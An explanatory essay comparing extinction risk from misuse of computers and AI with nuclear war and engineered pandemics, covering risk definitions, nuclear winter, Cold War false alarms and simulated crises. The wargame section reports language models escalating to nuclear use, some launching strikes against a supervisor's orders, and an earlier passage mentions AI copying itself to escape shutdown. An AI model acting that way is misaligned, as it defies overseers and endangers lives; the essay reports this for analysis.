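# Misuse of information technology and human extinction: how the risk compares with nuclear, biological and climate risks

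## What counts as extinction, what counts as misuse, and what it means to rank risks

People who want to do harm on a very large scale can use computers, networks and artificial intelligence (AI). Someone could feed a false alarm into the systems that control nuclear weapons, get a chatbot's help with a pathogen, black out a continent, flood a country with lies during a crisis, or use automated surveillance to hold power permanently. Researchers who study threats to the whole of humanity ask whether any of this could cause human extinction, and how the risk compares with nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change. Information technology fits awkwardly among these risks because software mostly does not kill people directly, as blast, infection and hunger do. In most of the proposed routes from a computer to extinction, some other hazard causes the deaths.

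The fear that misuse of information technology could cause human extinction is more recent than the fear of nuclear weapons. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces warnings of extinction by nuclear weapons back to Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell in the 1950s. For decades after that, only states could afford the means of mass destruction. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000) that this was about to end. A nuclear weapon takes rare materials, large plants and closely guarded information. Joy wrote that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would give small groups comparable power because they would need only knowledge, and he wanted scientists to give up some lines of research altogether. Three years later the British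 astronomer Martin Rees took up the theme in *Our Final Century?* and gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100.

History is only partly reassuring about misuse. In episode *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (2020), the interviewer Robert Wiblin remarked that disasters killing millions are far rarer than one would expect given how easy it is to cause harm. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), agreed that few people seem to want such disasters. But the record covers only the few people who had the means to cause them. Ord said that if a thousand or a million times as many people get those means, we can infer very little from past restraint.

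### How far apart the terms lie

Rees's even odds were for the collapse of civilisation, which is a much lower bar than human extinction. Civilisational collapse is the breakdown of states, trade and industry across the world, whether or not the survivors later rebuild. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, commonly set at a tenth of the world's population, but need not end it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of AI dangers, instead counts a risk as catastrophic when it *affects* about 10% of humanity, and gives the 1918 influenza as an example. That pandemic infected perhaps a third of the people then alive but killed 50 to 100 million, roughly 3% to 5% of them, so it would not qualify if the threshold were 10% killed.

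Extinction is the death of every human, or a fall to so few that the species cannot recover. Some forecasts put that point at 5,000 survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are stricter: for them extinction is complete only when the last human has died, and a population that has lost the ability to reproduce counts as a separate condition. With about 8.3 billion people alive in 2026, the arithmetic looks like this:

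| Event | Share of humanity dead | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| A war as deadly, in proportion, as the Second World War | 3% | 8.05 billion |
| Usual line for a global catastrophe | 10% | 7.5 billion |
| Return to the world population of about 1800 | 88% | 1 billion |
| One person in a hundred survives | 99% | 83 million |
| One person in ten thousand survives | 99.99% | 830,000 |
| The 5,000-survivor line | 99.99994% | 5,000 |

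Survivors at the catastrophe line outnumber survivors at the extinction line by about 1.5 million to one. Evidence that a hazard could kill a billion people is therefore weak evidence that it could kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point by looking at causes. They describe a series of transitions between an AI-related failure and extinction: harm in the physical world, spread on a large scale, failed attempts to stop it, a catastrophe for civilisation, and finally failure to survive or recover. Each transition needs its own argument, because people live in many places and conditions and some can adapt. The paper gives no probabilities, so it is useful as a checklist. The checklist is demanding because most of the alarming evidence about computers concerns the early transitions and not the last ones.

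Existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction. Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a line quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Extinction would do that, but so could events that leave many people alive. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord described a ruined planet where people remain foragers forever, and "a world in chains" under totalitarian rule. Such a dictatorship might kill no more people than other dictatorships do and still be an existential catastrophe, provided it never ended.

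It is hard to establish that a collapse would be permanent. Wiblin asked Ord about a planet that could feed only a billion people, a population that might lack the specialists and factories to advance. Ord answered that humanity had already built a world of a billion people once, and that survivors would know how many later technologies worked. He granted that some populations would be too small to advance, since ten people could not build spacecraft, and that a collapse that halved humanity's prospects would be about half as bad as losing them entirely. On his view, even the death of seven people in eight would probably be a global catastrophe and not an existential one. Past collapses cannot test this view because they were regional, with functioning societies elsewhere.

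### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person, group or state causes, deliberately or recklessly, with a technology that works as they direct. An example is a sect that uses a chatbot to guide it through growing a pathogen. Misuse does not include accidents, such as the unintended blackout of August 2003, when a software bug disabled the alarms in an Ohio power company's control room, the operators did not see their lines failing, and some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes, for example by copying itself to outside servers so that they cannot switch it off.

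Writers on AI define these categories differently, sometimes using the same word for different things. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen divide risks into misuse, accident and "structural" risk, which is harm that arises because a technology changes the conditions in which people and states act. The usual example is an arms race. Grey and Segerie use the categories of misuse, misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, and systemic risk. They treat accidents as a factor that worsens the other three. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin uses "accident" for a takeover by a misaligned AI, also called loss of control, and "misuse" for almost everything that follows from human decisions, including unrest over lost jobs and the decay of public debate.

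A published figure for "the risk from AI" often combines several of these. Martin draws on a 2019 survey by Clarke and colleagues in which researchers divided their probabilities among five scenarios of AI catastrophe and a residual "other". Based on the medians, war, misuse and "other" together received about 40% of the probability. The rest went to scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, suddenly or gradually. Quoting the total as the risk of misuse would therefore overstate that risk at least twofold. The split is also uncertain, because respondents rated their confidence at a median of 2 out of 7 and assigned 20% of the probability to "other". Ord's well-known estimate of one in ten for AI covers only unaligned AI, so it leaves out misuse.

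Some cases will fit more than one category under any scheme. Grey and Segerie point out that a person can misuse an AI system by corrupting its training, and that the system may then act against everyone's wishes. Such a case counts as misuse if classified by who started it, or as loss of control if classified by who could have stopped it.

### Direct causes and risk factors

A direct cause of extinction kills people itself, as a pathogen would. A risk factor raises the chance of catastrophe from other causes or weakens the response to them. Ord's standard example is war between great powers, which might leave most of humanity alive but push governments into building and using worse weapons. *Existential risk factor*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines the opposite, a security factor, as anything that lowers the chance of existential catastrophe.

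Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI is a risk factor, even without human-level intelligence, because it affects the balance of power and the security of information. They offer this as a hypothesis and deliberately set aside the ways AI might reduce risk, so their paper shows possible routes to greater risk but does not establish how large each one is.

Ord's measure is a way of getting at the size. Take the total existential risk as things stand, and subtract the total risk in a world where the factor is at its lowest:

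$$\text{contribution of } F = P(X \mid F \text{ as it stands}) - P(X \mid F \text{ at its lowest})$$

Here $F$ is the factor, $X$ is existential catastrophe, and the bar means "given". The result is in percentage points of probability, as for a direct risk, so one can compare a factor with a direct risk such as an asteroid impact. Ord guessed that great-power war contributes about a tenth of all existential risk this century.

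The contributions of different risks need not add up to the total risk, because they can overlap. Suppose the only threat to humanity were a biological weapon that a state would release only in a great war, and the total chance of extinction were 10%. Abolishing either war or biological weapons would remove the entire risk, so each contributes 10 percentage points, even though the total is only 10%.

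For information technology, the choice of "lowest" matters a good deal. A world without computers would lose disease monitoring and weather forecasts along with the malware. The useful comparison is with a world that has the same machines and in which nobody turns them to harmful or reckless ends. Against that baseline, the contribution of misuse to extinction is approximately a sum over hazards:

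$$\text{contribution of misuse} \approx \sum_h \big[P(h \mid \text{misuse}) - P(h \mid \text{no misuse})\big] \times P(\text{extinction} \mid h)$$

The letter $h$ ranges over hazards such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an infrastructure failure. The term in brackets is how much misuse raises the chance of that hazard. The last term is the chance that the hazard leads to extinction if it happens.

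Suppose, using invented numbers, that misuse raises the chance of nuclear war this century from 10% to 12%, and that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction. Misuse then adds 0.02 × 0.001, or 1 in 50,000, to the risk of extinction. Suppose misuse also raises the chance of an engineered pandemic by one percentage point, and that one such pandemic in a hundred would cause extinction. That adds 1 in 10,000, which is five times as much, even though the chance of a pandemic rose only half as much as the chance of nuclear war. Arden Koehler, who interviewed Ord alongside Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, made a similar point about risk factors in general, saying that how much one matters depends heavily on the size of the risks it acts on.

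The sum is only approximate, for two reasons. It treats the hazards as separate, when one war could bring missiles, pathogens and cyberattacks together. Ord is wary of stories about double catastrophes, because two independent events with a chance of 1 in 100 each coincide only once in 10,000 cases. He allows that a strong correlation would change this, and a war is exactly the kind of event that produces one. The sum also assumes that misuse changes how often a hazard strikes and not how deadly it is. Where misuse does both, write $p_0$ and $p_1$ for the chance of the hazard without and with misuse, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ for the chance that it then ends in extinction. The full change is

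$$p_1 q_1 - p_0 q_0 = (p_1 - p_0)\,q_1 + p_0\,(q_1 - q_0)$$

The second part covers, for example, lies about a vaccine that make an outbreak harder to stop. If a certain kind of pandemic has a 5% chance of happening with or without disinformation, and disinformation raises the chance that such a pandemic ends in extinction from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, then disinformation adds 1 in 20,000 to the overall risk of extinction.

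Measuring the risk of existential catastrophe instead of extinction changes how much a permanent dictatorship adds to the total risk. The chance that such a dictatorship ends in extinction may be close to zero, but it is an existential catastrophe by definition.

### Four things a ranking can order

The ranking of threats can change depending on whether they are ranked by the chance of a global catastrophe, the chance of extinction, the expected number of deaths, or the value of additional effort to reduce them. Suppose, of two more invented hazards, that the first has a 10% chance of striking this century and the second has a 1% chance. Either would typically kill two billion people, but one in a thousand events of the first kind would kill everyone, compared with one in twenty of the second. The second hazard is therefore less likely to strike but five times as likely to cause extinction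 this century (0.05% compared with 0.01%).

| | First hazard | Second hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a global catastrophe | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of extinction | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Expected deaths | about 200 million | about 23 million |

Expected deaths are the sum of each outcome's probability times its death toll. The first hazard is ten times as likely as the second to cause a catastrophe and has nearly ten times the expected deaths, but it is a fifth as likely to cause extinction. The ranking by deaths also depends on whom we count. If extinction would prevent a trillion people from ever living, and the toll includes them, the second hazard ranks higher. Similar reasoning underlies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim, which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen adopt, that preventing extinction is worth great effort even if extinction is very unlikely. Readers who give no weight to people who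 do not yet exist will still rank the first hazard higher, and more evidence about the hazards would not settle the disagreement over whether to count those people.

Martin's survey of misuse scenarios makes the same split. It scores each scenario's plausibility separately from its severity, meaning how likely it would be to end in existential catastrophe if it happened. Gradual decay of society through AI rates high for plausibility and moderate to low for severity, while war rates moderate for plausibility and high for severity. Martin names war the biggest threat overall, and acknowledges that the scores rest on intuition. Anyone who ranks threats has to decide how to weigh plausibility against severity, but few explain how they did so.

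Ranking existential risks by probability alone also assumes that the outcomes are about equally bad, as the EA Forum's *Total existential risk* states explicitly. The wiki editor Pablo (2022) defends this as a fair approximation, arguing that permanent collapse may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but both are vastly worse than a future in which humanity does well. He concedes that the method penalises a technology like AI, which adds to the risk but may also increase what humanity could achieve.

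The value of extra effort differs most from the other three, because it depends on what people are already doing. Ord starts from importance, tractability and neglectedness: how much risk there is, how far work can reduce it, and how few people already work on it. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* applies that test to war. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly from war in the next century between 0.05% and 2%, then lowers the problem's priority because thousands of people in governments and universities already work on it and progress looks very difficult. A smaller risk that nobody is working on could rank higher. Even large risk factors do badly on this test, and Ord worried about his own concept for that reason. Nearly everything in society affects a big factor such as international tension, so one more person's work on it changes little, and people may use the idea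 to justify whatever they already wanted to work on.

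## Nuclear war: how deadly it could be, and how false information could start one

Nuclear war could kill more people in an afternoon than any other hazard that computers might help start. Blast, heat and radiation would kill tens or hundreds of millions of people. Whether a war could threaten the whole species depends mostly on how it would affect the weather, and therefore harvests in countries that were not hit.

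### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear winter is the cooling and crop failure that soot from burning cities could cause. Scientists first described it in the early 1980s, when the world had about five times as many warheads as it has now, and their account of the basic mechanism has changed little since. The flash of a nuclear explosion sets fire to material kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires as it wrecks buildings. Where there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and drives a column of hot smoke upward.

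The effect of a nuclear war on the climate depends heavily on how high the smoke rises. Rain and snow wash soot out of the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot can stay for years in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up and lies above the weather. It can also climb further, because the dark particles absorb sunlight and warm the air around them. The soot reduces the sunlight reaching the ground, so land cools, rainfall drops and growing seasons shorten. The worst crop losses come in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere.

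In 2022 an international team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated how many people would starve. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, and used the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight to model maize, rice, soybeans, wheat and sea fish. They then calculated the calories left in each country, assuming that the food trade stops and that people eat half the grain they now feed to animals. They also assumed that each country gives a survival ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can, and that everyone else starves by the end of the second year.

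| War | Soot reaching the stratosphere | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, smallest case | 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan, largest case | 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies against Russia | 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

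In the smallest war, crop calories fall by 7% over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since world records began in 1961. In the largest, they fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. The team used the 2010 population, about 6.7 billion in the countries studied. By that count, the smallest war kills about 4% of humanity, which is below the usual 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, and the other two kill far more than 10%.

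The starvation figures depend on politics as well as weather. In the team's model, there would be enough food for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. The 2.5 billion deaths in that row result from the cold combined with an end to food trade between countries. With 150 million tonnes of soot, there would not be enough food for everyone, however it was shared.

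### How much soot would rise

Scientists disagree most about whether burning cities would send soot high enough to cool the planet much. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, simulated the 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan from start to finish. Their fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the great majority of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where the weather removed it before it could have much effect. When the same group instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, their climate model showed about as much cooling as earlier models had, so the two sides largely agree about what soot does at that height. University scientists replied that Los Alamos had simulated fires in a thinly built area with far less fuel than a dense South Asian city contains.

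Wildfires provide some real-world evidence that soot rises when sunlight heats it. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 entered the stratosphere, kept rising as the sun warmed it, and drifted around the world for months. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, about 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war scenario, and trees burn differently from apartment blocks.

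In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) attributes the disagreement to where researchers work. Those at universities and civilian agencies mostly find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross argues that the laboratories have an interest in keeping a first strike credible. Severe cooling would undermine that credibility, because even a successful strike could ruin the attacker's own harvests. He sides with the university scientists but grants that much of the uncertainty is real. The laboratories' interests may explain their doubts, but they aren't evidence of how high the smoke would rise.

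The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress, did not choose between the competing estimates. The committee ran no models of its own, and radioactive fallout was outside its task. It traced the effects of nuclear war from detonation to famine and found that uncertainty builds up at every step. The gaps in knowledge are widest for the fires and their emissions, and for the final effects on society, which depend on how people and markets react. The committee also thought a state was more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. Its largest baseline scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 behind the estimate of 5.3 billion deaths. Halving the warheads would not necessarily halve the harm, because once the smoke is thick enough, extra smoke blocks little extra light.

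The 5.3 billion figure therefore assumes a very large war against cities that burn well, and smoke that rises. It also assumes that every government rations its food perfectly, which would be hard in a country whose capital had just been destroyed. The committee wants several modelling groups to run the same scenarios to show how their results differ, and a United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

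### Why most authors expect survivors

Even the largest war in the 2022 study leaves about a billion people alive, 200,000 times the 5,000-survivor line for extinction.

Geography accounts for much of this. The likely targets and the worst of the cold are in the Northern Hemisphere. In the simulations, Australia keeps enough wheat to feed its people and New Zealand suffers less than most countries, though both would probably have to cope with refugees. Survivors could also eat fish. Wild sea fish supply only about 0.5% of humanity's calories, but in normal times that is enough to feed some 30 million people. The catch would shrink after a war, though by less than harvests on land. To cause extinction, a war would have to leave every coast, island and southern farming district unable to support even a few thousand people.

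Fallout is more local than many people assume. Its radiation weakens about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is roughly a thousandth of its level at one hour. Large numbers of people downwind of the targets could die, but people on the other side of the equator would receive much less radiation. RAND's analysts also judged that nuclear weapons were unlikely to cause human extinction.

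The survivors might not recover. The 2022 study leaves out the loss of fuel, fertiliser and medicine, damage to the ozone layer, epidemics, and further fighting over food, all of which could leave fewer than a billion survivors. Nobody has a tested model of how these effects would combine over ten cold years. Extinction would still require them to kill nearly everyone who survived the war itself. Any one nuclear war therefore probably has a small chance of causing extinction, which limits how much a computer that starts such a war can add to the risk of extinction.

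### Three alarms that were wrong

Computers have reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. Three cases from the Cold War are well documented. In two of them, people could check the alarm against separate sensors, and in the third, an officer had to rely on his own judgement.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. Missile crews went on higher alert, and fighter aircraft took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radar stations that supplied the raw data, and none had detected a launch. The alarm was over in minutes. Test software running on a computer connected to the live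 warning network had generated a training scenario designed to look like a real attack. Afterwards the Air Force built a separate site for such tests.

The next summer's alarm was much less convincing. On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then about 200. The numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines, but NORAD's screens were clear, and its staff confirmed that no sensor had detected anything. The fault recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a chip worth 46 cents in a communications computer. To test the line, the computer constantly sent messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros in the space for the number of missiles. The failing chip turned some of the zeros into twos, and the receiving computers had no adequate way to detect the error.

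On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, and ground radar could not yet confirm it because missiles would have taken several more minutes to come into view. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, distrusted the new system and reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles. He reported a false alarm to his superiors, though he later put his confidence that night at about even. The satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so nobody can say whether a different report from him would have led to war.

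The check on the false alarm was weaker in 1983 than in 1979. In 1979 the attack shown on the screens was plausible, and only the separate sensors contradicted it. In 1983 those sensors could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, so the only check was one man's sense of what a real attack would look like.

### What a deliberate deception would change

A fault is random, whereas an intruder can study the checks in advance. The value of a second sensor depends on its independence from the first, which a standard rule of probability makes exact:

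$$\text{odds of attack after two alarms} = \text{odds before} \times L_1 \times L_2$$

Each $L$ is how many times more likely that sensor is to raise an alarm when an attack is real than when it is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of an attack on an ordinary day are one to a million, and that $L$ is 1,000 for each sensor. One alarm raises the odds to one to a thousand, and a second, independent alarm makes them even. In a grave crisis, the odds might start at one to a thousand. One alarm would then make them even, and a second would raise them to a thousand to one in favor of an attack.

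Suppose an intruder controls both feeds. The second alarm then carries no information, so $L_2$ is really 1, but officers who still believe the sensors are independent will multiply by a thousand anyway. The intruder could also fake an attack of plausible size, avoiding the clues that exposed the false alarms of 1980 and 1983. They could wait for a moment when leaders already expected the worst, such as the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

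Even without faking missiles, someone who cut a government's communications or blinded one of its satellites could make it think an attack was about to begin. A spy who broke into a command network just to read it might cause the same fear, since the victim could not easily tell espionage from preparation for a strike. False information could also reach leaders from outside the warning system, through a forged video of an order or a fake report of an explosion.

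AI is relevant here mostly as decision support, meaning software that combines many streams of data and gives commanders an assessment or a list of options. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) reports the view of the head of US Strategic Command that a human will always make the final decision, but that AI could conceivably become part of the systems that inform it. The magazine's experts warn against relying heavily on software whose reasoning nobody can inspect. If such software merged satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single score, officers could no longer compare the sources one by one, as the Americans did in 1979. There is no data from a real nuclear attack to train or test it on. And an officer in Petrov's position would have to overrule a system that had usually been right. The software could also help, if it flagged inconsistent data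 or spotted a forgery sooner than people could. Its effect depends partly on whether engineers add it as another independent check or place it between officers and the existing checks.

Several safeguards do not depend on any single computer. The United States looks for missiles with both infrared satellites and ground radar, which detect different physical signs of an attack. Officers at separate command posts confer before an alarm goes to the president. Launch orders need authentication codes, and crews work in pairs or larger groups. Parts of the system have also been hard to reach from outside, partly because of their age. Until 2019, one US network for sending launch messages ran on eight-inch floppy disks. Most importantly, a state with missile submarines at sea can absorb a first strike and retaliate later, so its leaders do not need to decide within minutes. The US and Russian governments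 have nevertheless kept the option of firing before enemy warheads land, which is why a false alarm is so dangerous. No one is publicly known to have deliberately fed a false attack into a nuclear warning system.

### Language models in simulated crises

Defence ministries are already trying out large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for analysis and planning, so researchers have tested what these models recommend in a crisis. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented countries. According to Discover Magazine's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack*, they used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and in each game one model played every country. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all the models escalated at first, that peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones, and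 that most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. The same paper describes a 2025 test of 12 newer models in which some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and human national-security experts the same scenario, a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', and changed with the details of the scenario.

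The most discussed study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) from King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random "accident" sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended.

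The models readily made threats and rarely backed down. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning those aimed at forces in the disputed area, in 95% of games. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

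Accounts of the 95% figure differ on what it measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied it to threats. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, took it as the share of games in which at least one side made nuclear signals. In Payne's paper, that happened in every game, and 95% is the share of games in which both sides signalled and also the share with tactical nuclear use. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, complained that the public had heard of bloodthirsty machines using nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The complaint is fair about all-out war, but the figure matches Payne's count for tactical weapons.

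The rules of the game explain some of this behaviour. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. Some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders had a written profile with a high tolerance for risk. A model that followed these instructions had good reasons to escalate. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer versions have since replaced all three models.

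A very different test gave much calmer results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They put each version of each scenario to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but nuclear threats made up between 8% and 22% of answers, depending on the model. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. They chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Language may also have an effect. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding,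 the subject of *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

Under 2% and 95% are closer than they look, because one counts single answers and the other counts whole games. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns and so about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would see it at least once:

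$$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 0.47$$

The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules, the deadlines and how each side reacted to the other. For a real crisis, this suggests looking at a model's recommendations over many rounds as well as its first answer.

The simulations left out much of how a real government makes decisions. A president has advisers, allies, a military chain of command and a family who live in a target city. In the simulations, a single model stood in for all of them, and its score fell when it lost territory but not when its citizens died. Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with theirs, so we cannot tell from their percentages whether the models are more warlike than people. The war games are poor evidence of how often an AI would start a war, but better evidence that a model's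 advice can change with the wording, the deadline or repetition of the question, which is a serious defect in an adviser. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence institute RUSI, likewise argues that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation and risk, rather than make launch decisions itself.

### The end of New START and the promise of human control

New START, the last treaty that limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It could be extended only once, and the two governments had done that in 2021. Inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for one more year if the United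 States did the same. Nine days before the treaty expired, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026) called on both countries to keep to the central limits, exchange data and begin talks on what should follow. It also said that nuclear adversaries had almost no communication about how to keep their rivalry stable.

With New START's cap gone, each side can put more warheads on the missiles it already has, and a larger war could burn more cities. Each side also lost the treaty's data exchanges and notifications, which showed it the other's normal activity and so helped officers judge an unexpected signal. A separate 1988 agreement, under which the two countries notify each other before ballistic missile launches, did not depend on New START.

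Governments have been more willing to make promises about AI. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in some form, that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. North Korea and Israel are the exceptions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the commitment jointly in November 2024. Such promises require little of governments, since no nuclear power has announced a wish to hand the decision to a machine. They are also hard to verify, since no state will open its command software to a rival. And they cover only the final decision, so a government could keep its promise even if its leader had minutes to choose from a list of options that a language model had drawn up.

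## Engineered pandemics: how much AI adds to the danger

A pathogen copies itself inside people, who then carry it to others, whereas a nuclear warhead does its damage only once. If every case infected two more people, 33 rounds of infection would be enough, on paper, to reach everyone alive, because 2 to the power of 33 is about 8.6 billion. How well a disease spreads therefore matters much more than how much of the pathogen someone releases. Bill Joy's fear of small groups also applies here, because vaccine makers and university laboratories already use much of the equipment and knowledge needed to grow a pathogen.

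Small groups have a poor record with biological weapons so far. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with science degrees, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s apparently made nobody seriously ill. It killed with nerve gas instead, including on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who would have had the skills that Aum lacked. Neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin spreads from person to person the way influenza does, so we can't infer from these cases whether a small group could start a pandemic.

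### Why a disease would probably leave survivors

Epidemiologists write $R_0$ for the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. In the simplest standard model, everybody mixes with everybody else and nobody changes their behaviour. The share $s$ of people who never catch the disease is then the solution of

$$s = e^{-R_0(1-s)}$$

Some people escape infection because each newly infected person meets fewer others who can still catch the disease. Suppose the disease kills everyone it infects. This is an extreme assumption, since smallpox killed about 30% of the people it infected.

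| $R_0$ | Share who escape infection | Survivors out of 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.7 billion |
| 3 | 6% | 490 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | 58 million |
| 10 | 0.005% | 380,000 |
| 14.3 | 0.00006% | 5,000 |

To leave only 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to be about as contagious as measles, whose $R_0$ is usually put at 12 to 18, and kill everyone who caught it. A disease that infected everyone in the world and killed 99% of them would leave more than 80 million survivors.

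Real populations mix much less than the model assumes. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept ships away, and the territory had no influenza deaths. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. Today's isolated populations include remote islanders, Antarctic crews and forest peoples who avoid outsiders. To escape an engineered pandemic, they would have to stay isolated until the disease died out elsewhere, which would be harder if animals also carried it.

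Deadliness also tends to limit how far a pathogen spreads, because people who are dead or bedridden meet few others. When Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its rabbits, the virus at first killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains had taken over, because rabbits that lived longer passed on more virus. The rabbits also became more resistant. The tendency has exceptions, such as HIV, which kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, but only after years in which they can infect others.

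People would also act to protect themselves. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's genetic sequence being published, and masks, air filters and quarantine can work against an airborne disease before anyone has identified it. Covid-19 killed well under 1% of humanity. A disease that killed half the people it infected would frighten people into much stricter precautions, though it might also keep workers away from the power stations and food depots that people need in order to stay at home.

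None of this makes extinction by disease impossible. A skin fungus has probably wiped out about 90 species of frogs and other amphibians since the mid-20th century. It infects many species, so it can persist in one while it wipes out another. A virus that depends on human hosts has no other species to persist in.

### Mirror life

An organism that could live without human hosts and that the immune system could not recognise would remove several of these protections at once. Biologists worry that mirror life could be such an organism, a risk that does not depend on AI.

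Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be an artificial cell with these reversed. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems, which recognise molecules partly by their shape, might largely fail to detect such a cell. The viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through soil and water and infect animals, crops and people, including people who had never been near an infected person.

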